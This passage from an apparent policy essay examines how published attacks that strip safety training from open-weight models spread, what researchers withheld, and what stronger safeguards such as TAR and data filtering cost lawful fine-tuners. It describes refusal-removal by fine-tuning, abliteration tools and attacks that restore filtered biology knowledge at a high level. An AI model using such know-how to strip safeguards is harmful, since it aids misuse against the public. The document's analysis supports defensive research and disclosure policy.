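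Published attacks can become usable by less skilled people in stages. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that these people find it hard to apply a paper without practical tools, but that such a paper often prompts others to make the method easier to use. Abliteration roughly followed this path, going from a research finding in 2024 to an automated public tool by November 2025. If the first researchers to publish a method withhold their code, they delay its wider use only until someone else writes the code.

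Publishing a defence can help attackers too. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model built to generate and detect fake news, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. Anyone who can obtain a defended model can also practise against it in private. Kuo and colleagues disclose that their defence doesn't stop fine-tuning, so attackers know to use it. But an attacker with the weights would soon have learned this by trying fine-tuning, so this disclosure probably does little harm.

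### What researchers chose to release

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) is one of the more cautious publications. Its researchers, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, kept the weights of their altered model private and took precautions against theft so that others would not misuse it. They also withheld their dataset and exact methods to keep anyone from repeating the work and misusing the result.

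This restraint doesn't seem to have gained much time. Nine months later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that standard methods could remove the safety training from a newer Llama model within minutes. Keeping a dataset secret does little good if an attacker can easily assemble another, as they can for removing refusals.

Qi and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice and published their code, with good reason. Their targets were experimental versions of small Llama models, which probably few people relied on for protection, and most of their attacks were slight variations on ones the defences' developers had already described. The study showed developers that two promising defences were unreliable while giving attackers little new information.

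The study also involved some cooperation with Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR and whose work it criticised. The developers thank five members of the study's team for useful discussions. They also asked the team to test a newer version of TAR, which failed too. This resembles giving a software company time to prepare a patch, except that the new version did not fix copies of the old one.

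Kuo and colleagues describe known attacks in detail and propose a defence in the same paper. They don't discuss whether publication might help attackers, or mention warning anyone beforehand. Since they applied the defences to public models themselves, they didn't expose any particular company's product. Publishing the defence gives developers something to build on.

OpenAI had more to withhold, because Wallace and colleagues spent far more effort than a hobbyist could on making gpt-oss dangerous. Releasing the altered weights would have saved even a fairly well-funded attacker a lot of work. They kept those weights private and published only a high-level description of the training. They acknowledge that the description could help adversaries, but judge that, because it is only high-level, the benefits of transparency outweigh this risk. The description is most useful to people with a strong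 reinforcement learning system, many of whom could have thought of the same approach.

Wallace and colleagues discuss this under the heading "Responsible disclosure", a term from software security. The term fits their case better than most because OpenAI attacked its own model, gpt-oss, before releasing it, and could still have changed the model or kept it closed if the results had been worse. A developer no longer has that choice when an outside researcher attacks a model that has already been released.

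Dombrowski and colleagues released an open-source toolkit that removes a model's safeguards and measures what it can then do. They argue that outsiders need it because public information doesn't suggest that leading open-weight developers run rigorous tests of this kind. The toolkit makes testing cheaper for a university or a small developer, but a technically minded hobbyist can use it too. When it was released, removing refusals took more skill than it does now, because the tool that automated this came out several months later. The decision to publish the toolkit is easier to defend if developers use it before releasing a model.

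These researchers followed no common rule. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted both a study by Qi and colleagues, who published their code, and a paper by Wallace and colleagues, who withheld their altered weights, so neither choice ruled out acceptance there. It is unclear from these two cases whether reviewers would expect a private warning, or would object if someone published a much more dangerous model.

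### Which attackers each restriction affects

The table assumes that the author is at least a skilled specialist and that nobody else has published the same thing. The entries are judgements based on Shevlane and Dafoe's framework and the cases above, because none of these researchers measured who used their work.

| What the researcher withholds | Attackers it holds back most | What defenders lose |
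|---|---|---|
| The finding that a safeguard fails | Specialists and hobbyists who wouldn't have tried that attack | A warning before they rely on the safeguard |
| The code | Hobbyists; specialists can often rewrite it | An easy way to check and repeat the result |
| The training data | People without harm skill, if good data is scarce | A common test for comparing defences |
| The altered weights | Casual users, and anyone who can't afford the retraining | Usually little, if the method is clear |
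| The target model | Everyone who couldn't build a similar one | All lawful uses of an open model |

The case for withholding is clearest for altered weights, because releasing them gives casual users a ready-to-use model and other researchers can usually test a defence without them. Withholding them would somewhat hinder a university team that can't afford to repeat OpenAI's retraining, but OpenAI could host the altered model for such a team to test.

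Withholding the finding is much harder to justify, because developers need it far more than capable attackers do. Withholding code is easier to justify than withholding the finding, but the case depends on the attack. For an attack on ordinary refusals, hobbyists already have better tools than most research code, so keeping the code private achieves very little. For a new method that breaks a previously unbroken defence, withholding the code could delay hobbyists until a specialist rewrites it. The researcher could meanwhile share it privately with people who want to check the result.

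Withholding an attack's training data matters most when the attack targets a filtered model, because a well-chosen collection of papers saves hobbyists the part of the work that requires expertise in the harmful subject. Withholding the data used to remove refusals protects almost nobody, because that data is so easy to replace.

Only the developer can fully withhold the target model, and it has to decide before release. Researchers still have some choice over what they attack. They can filter a harmless technical subject out of a small model, then measure how much work it takes to restore it. Creţu and colleagues did something similar with images, using a child wearing glasses as a substitute for abuse imagery. Such a test would let developers estimate the safeguard's strength without anyone assembling a dangerous dataset. The estimate might be wrong for the dangerous subject if the literature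 on it is harder to find or understand.

### Warning developers before a release

Private warnings can do the most good while a developer can still change the model. Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment partly because it gives the developer a period of limited access in which to find problems and adjust the safeguards or the release plan. During that period, outside researchers could fine-tune the model on the developer's servers and report any successful attack to the developer. The developer could then fix the weakness, and the researchers could publish when the developer released the weights or abandoned the release.

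A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws privately, would also work better before the weights are released. If the company pays for an attack on weights it has already released, it may buy some silence and useful information for its next model, but it can't protect anyone from the released model. Requiring permanent silence would leave other developers relying on the same weak method.

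Keeping an attack secret for long is impractical because an attack on ordinary refusal training is likely to work on models from many companies. A researcher would have to warn all of them, and a secret shared by dozens of companies may not last. Shorter notice would often be enough, with a deadline tied to the next important release. In Arora and colleagues' model, the deadline pushes a slow company to write a patch sooner. For open-weight models, it could discourage a developer from releasing another model with a weakness it already knows about.

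A private warning could help some defenders outside the AI industry even after a model has been released. If a researcher found a way to restore a filtered model's knowledge of dangerous biology with little training, companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA might tighten their checks before the news became public. The researcher could publish the finding and the amount of training it took, but keep the dataset and the altered weights private. Developers would know how far to trust the filter, and a hobbyist would still have to find and judge the biology papers needed to repeat the attack.

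## What stronger safeguards cost lawful fine-tuners

A developer who learns that a safeguard is weak can strengthen it in the next model, but the stronger safeguard may also hinder many users who mean no harm. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way whatever the user plans to do with the model. A biologist developing a vaccine and one planning an attack might even fine-tune their models on the same papers.

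Skilled lawful users can remove a weak safeguard that gets in their way, but not a strong one. A strong safeguard may make the model less capable from release or worse at learning new tasks. The model may also lack knowledge in dual-use fields, where the same facts serve lawful and harmful purposes. Working around any of these problems may take extra computing power or expertise.

### Ability lost before anyone fine-tunes

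The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge covering 57 subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, left out those closest to the subject they were blocking, so the scores show damage to knowledge that TAR was not meant to affect.

| Safeguard | Model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, blocking biology | Llama, 8 billion weights | 67.3% | 54.7% |
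| TAR, blocking chemistry | Llama, 8 billion weights | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| TAR, blocking hacking | Llama, 8 billion weights | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| Strict data filtering, biology | Trained from scratch, 6.9 billion weights | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Milder data filtering, biology | Trained from scratch, 6.9 billion weights | 44.9% | 44.8% |

The last two rows come from O'Brien and colleagues, whose models started from much lower scores. Guessing scores 25%, so it is fairer to compare what share of its lead over guessing each model lost. That share was about 30% for the biology version of TAR, about 9% for the strict filter and almost zero for the milder filter.

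How much TAR lowers a model's general score depends partly on λ₁, the weight its formula gives to making attacks fail. When Tamirisa and colleagues lowered λ₁ from 4 to 1, the general score rose from 54.7% to 62.5%, while the average biology score after an attack rose only from 35.2% to 39.9%. A developer could therefore keep most of the resistance while losing less than half as much of the general score. The four other defences they compared on biology lowered the general score by at most 2.3 points, but fine-tuning undid most of their effect.

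Using TAR to protect refusals also made the model worse at conversation. Its score on MT-Bench, in which another AI model grades its replies out of ten, fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that 6.3 is still higher than the scores of some fairly capable open-weight models.

Independent testing in *TamperBench* found a larger loss, about 27 points on the harder knowledge test. About eight of those points came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, did even more damage. They cut Llama models' scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, so low that few people would want to fine-tune those models.

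The damage probably extends beyond test questions. When tampering lowered a model's score on this test by at least a tenth, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding usually fell by at least a tenth too. The researchers didn't check whether these scores also fall when a defence lowers the test score.

Better settings can reduce the loss. Tuning the Booster defence cut the loss on one Llama model from 14 points to 8, and tuning helped in five of the six cases the researchers tried. But they chose these settings to resist a weak attack, so the result is mainly useful to developers worried about accidental damage.

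The evidence that data filtering does little harm to a model's general abilities is encouraging but limited. Averaged over MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading, the unfiltered model scored 56.1%, the strictly filtered one 55.5% and the mildly filtered one 57.9%. Removing biology text is unlikely to improve a model's reading, so some of these differences are probably chance. O'Brien and colleagues also report two MMLU scores for the unfiltered model, 44.9% and 45.7%, which is another reason to give little weight to a one-point gap. They warn that removing so much text could change a model's behaviour in ways that standard tests miss.

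### Learning something new

A model can do well on tests at release and still be hard to adapt. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two TAR models on economics texts. The model with its biology knowledge blocked improved from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, and the one with its chemistry knowledge blocked improved from 58.6% to 62.8%. Neither recovered much of the blocked knowledge. TAR doesn't prevent all learning, but the researchers didn't fine-tune an ordinary Llama model the same way, so it is unclear how much more an unprotected model would have gained.

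Economics is also an easy case because it has little in common with biology or chemistry. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR keeps an attacker from recovering dangerous knowledge, the attacked model's general ability also ends up low. They consider this the attacker's problem, but warn that lawful users could also end up with a poor model if blocked material gets into their training data.

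The material a safeguard blocks is hard to keep out of fine-tuning data. A supposedly harmless dataset that Tamirisa and colleagues used to build TAR turned out to contain a significant amount of the material they were trying to block, and they had to clean it and retrain their models. A small company fine-tuning a medical chatbot would be less likely to notice the problem and might conclude that the model was bad.

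The same worry applies to SEAM, a safeguard meant to damage a model when someone trains it to be harmful. It should not affect ordinary fine-tuning as long as lawful examples push the weights in a different direction from harmful ones. That condition is plausible for legal documents but much less so for virology. A fair test would train protected and unprotected copies on the same lawful virology papers, then compare how much each learned and how much general ability each lost.

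Filtering should interfere less with new learning, because a filtered model contains nothing that resists training. A side experiment by O'Brien and colleagues fits this expectation. They fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice exercises, after removing those their keyword list flagged. The two models changed in similar ways. The unfiltered model gained 9.7 points on a test of predicting the last word of a passage and lost 2.1 on MMLU, while the filtered model gained 7.6 and lost 3.2. However, the exercises mostly taught an exam format, which isn't why people fine-tune models. In their other harmless fine-tuning, on Wikipedia articles, they tested only whether the missing biology knowledge came back.

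*TamperBench* also includes harmless fine-tuning, but its main comparison scores general knowledge and harmfulness, not how well the model learned the task. A developer choosing a safeguard therefore has some evidence about what a protected model knows at release, but very little about how useful it will be to a hospital or law firm that fine-tunes it.

### What a filter throws away

O'Brien and colleagues built their list of 6,178 keywords by having a language model pick out terms from 15,231 papers on sensitive biology. Some of the keywords are names of dangerous viruses, but others are ordinary terms in medicine and laboratory work, such as "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "bioinformatics".

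The list caught 98% of the sensitive documents in the researchers' test collections, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless, depending on the collection. The harmless share was probably higher in the actual training data, where the strict filter removed 8.42% of the documents, or about 35 million. In another version, a trained classifier checked the flagged documents and removed only those it scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which came to 0.94% of all documents. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents the strict filter removed were harmless.

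The milder filter also used the classifier, discarding anything that scored above about 0.01. A random sample of what it discarded includes a review of research on Crohn's disease, a summary of work that might help lung transplant patients, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a college basketball tournament that Covid-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about hiding source code. O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk losing harmless documents rather than keeping dangerous ones, and they expect that better engineering would reduce the errors.

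A general test can hide a severe loss in one field. If a filter cut a model's score by 20 points in four of MMLU's 57 subjects and changed nothing else, the average would fall by only 1.4 points. The actual loss was concentrated in sensitive biology. On the study's own revised multiple-choice test of that field, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%, so filtering removed about 40% of the model's lead over guessing. The developer would want this result, but the test covers subjects such as viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in some vaccines and gene therapies, so the same loss would be a drawback for a gene therapy company.

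### A laboratory adapting a model to vaccine research

A university laboratory might want to adapt an open-weight model to help its staff read the literature on viruses, compare vaccine designs and check laboratory plans. The laboratory has two good graphics processors, several thousand papers and people who understand them. How much trouble a safeguard causes the laboratory depends on which kind the developer chose.

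Ordinary refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model. If the model won't discuss how a virus infects cells, a competent programmer can fix that with a little fine-tuning. The main burden on the laboratory is a few days' work and perhaps having to explain to the university why it is removing a safety feature. The fine-tuning may also remove refusals the laboratory would rather keep.

A model trained on filtered data follows instructions but doesn't know enough virology. The laboratory can most easily fix this by supplying the relevant papers with each question, which filtering doesn't prevent. This works less well for questions that draw on hundreds of papers at once. The laboratory could instead train the model on virology, but even the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models only partly restored the missing knowledge. The same resistance that hinders attackers would therefore leave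 the laboratory paying for computing and still getting an inferior model.

Filtering burdens the laboratory less than it burdens most hobbyists, because the laboratory's staff can tell good papers from bad ones. A malicious microbiologist can do the same, and no filter can hinder that person without also hindering the laboratory. If the developer adds circuit breaking to stop the model from using papers supplied to it, the laboratory also loses its easiest remedy, supplying papers, until it removes the circuit breaking by fine-tuning.

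A safeguard that resisted all fine-tuning would prevent the laboratory from teaching the model anything, including the laboratory's own abbreviations and report format. No method comes close to this. TAR is designed to be selective, but a safeguard against dangerous biology might still interfere with a laboratory whose lawful papers are about viruses. The training could fail or leave the model worse at everything else, and the laboratory would then be better off using a different model.

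These predictions come from tests on other tasks, since none of the experiments with TAR or filtered models described here involved vaccine research. The missing knowledge might affect a laboratory's work very little or severely hinder it.

### Who pays

A large drug company can afford a specialised model or a contract for a closed model with fewer restrictions. A start-up or university department often chooses an open-weight model because it can't afford either, or because its data must stay on its own computers. Strong safeguards therefore cause the most difficulty for users with the least money for alternatives.

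Small developers face costs too. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used little computing, but it depended on a collection of expert-sorted papers from the project behind the WMDP questions, which cost more than $200,000. A $476,000 contract covered all their training runs. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who finds a mistake in a filter only after training may have to start from scratch. Developers can add TAR to a finished model, but building it for a model with 8 billion weights took eight high-end processors, and Tamirisa and colleagues say that larger models would be harder.

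Filtering training data could also disadvantage speakers of languages with little text online. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English, and they suspect that this is why it discarded some translation exercises, including a harmless set of English sentences to translate into French, one of them about monitoring droughts. Losing a few such documents hardly matters for French, but it could matter for a language with very little training text, where each document is a larger share of the total. The results can't show how large this effect is, because the study's tests and most of its training text were in English. Casper and colleagues list the internet's many languages and biases in content moderation among the reasons why filtering is difficult at scale.

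Safety researchers need to do many of the things attackers do. They fine-tune models to find out what an attacker could extract, and a safeguard that resisted everyone would make this harder for outside researchers who have less computing power than a determined attacker. Users who find a fault in a released model, such as a bias against some group of patients, also need to change the weights to correct it. The developer can't recall the faulty copies, so a safeguard that made the weights hard to change would also make the faults hard to fix.

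Some stronger safeguards benefit lawful fine-tuners, though. A company that trains a model on its customer service records usually wants the model to keep refusing dangerous requests afterwards. In *TamperBench*, a defence called CRL reduced the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 without lowering the Llama model's test score. CRL did almost nothing against deliberate attacks, so it mainly protects against weakening safeguards by accident.

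### When users choose another model

Lawful users who find a protected model frustrating can switch to another model, as many Stable Diffusion users did when they went back to version 1.5. Lawful users also make the compressed versions, add-ons and instructions that casual users depend on. If they move to a less protected model, that model becomes easier for everyone to use, including people who mean harm.

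Commey's illustrative figures show how much movement a safeguard could survive. There, safeguards deterred 62% of opportunistic misuse and broke even at about 33%. If a share s of would-be misusers switched to an equally capable model with no working safeguard, and nothing else changed, the deterrence share would fall to

0.62 × (1 − s)

It would reach 33% when s was about 47%. If more than about half of would-be misusers left, the safeguard's burdens would outweigh its benefits, and if all of them left, it would protect nobody. The threshold would be somewhat less strict if lawful users who left also escaped those burdens.

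How many people would switch to another model depends mostly on the alternatives. If a protected model is much better than the others, both lawful and malicious users have a reason to stay. If several similar models exist, a safeguard that lowers a model's score on a general test by 12 points could easily make users switch. A light filter might not drive them away, but the popularity of gpt-oss-120b is only weak evidence of this, because its filter seems to have removed too little for users to object to.

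Even if most users left, the safeguard could still hold back someone who is planning a catastrophe and needs an ability that only the protected model has. That benefit ends once a rival releases an equally capable model without the safeguard, so a developer acting alone may lose most of its users in exchange for a few months of protection.

### Narrow filters and restricted access

Defenders of filtering can reply that most of these drawbacks are avoidable. The filter in O'Brien and colleagues' study was crude, yet it had little effect on general ability. When they checked flagged documents with the classifier throughout training, instead of discarding them all, the average score on sensitive biology was 30.5%, against 29.9% for the strict filter, so restoring harmless documents reduced protection very little. The version that discarded only 0.94% of documents would be a better test of how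 narrow a filter can be, but they released it without including it in their main comparisons.

I'd expect this reply to hold for most users.

A lawyer or a translator loses almost nothing when a model knows less virology, but a vaccine laboratory would lose knowledge it needs even if the filter were perfectly accurate. Narrow filtering may be impossible for hacking because offensive and defensive skills are entangled, which Casper and colleagues regard as an open problem.

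The developer could help the laboratory by publishing the filtered model and giving approved users access to an unfiltered version. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for closed models, in which the developer would let only trusted users' models consult a database of dual-use knowledge. This could also work with a filtered open-weight model if the database stayed on a controlled server. The laboratory could keep its own adapted model but would have to send some of its questions to that server.

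Giving laboratories the unfiltered weights would be more convenient but much riskier. If 50 laboratories each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%, and a leak would be as permanent as any other release. Hosting the unfiltered model avoids this risk, but its users would then depend on the developer for access, privacy and price, and avoiding that dependence is part of why they chose an open-weight model. Somebody would also have to decide who qualifies. A well-known university would probably get approval quickly, while a small company or an independent researcher in a poorer country might wait months or never hear back.
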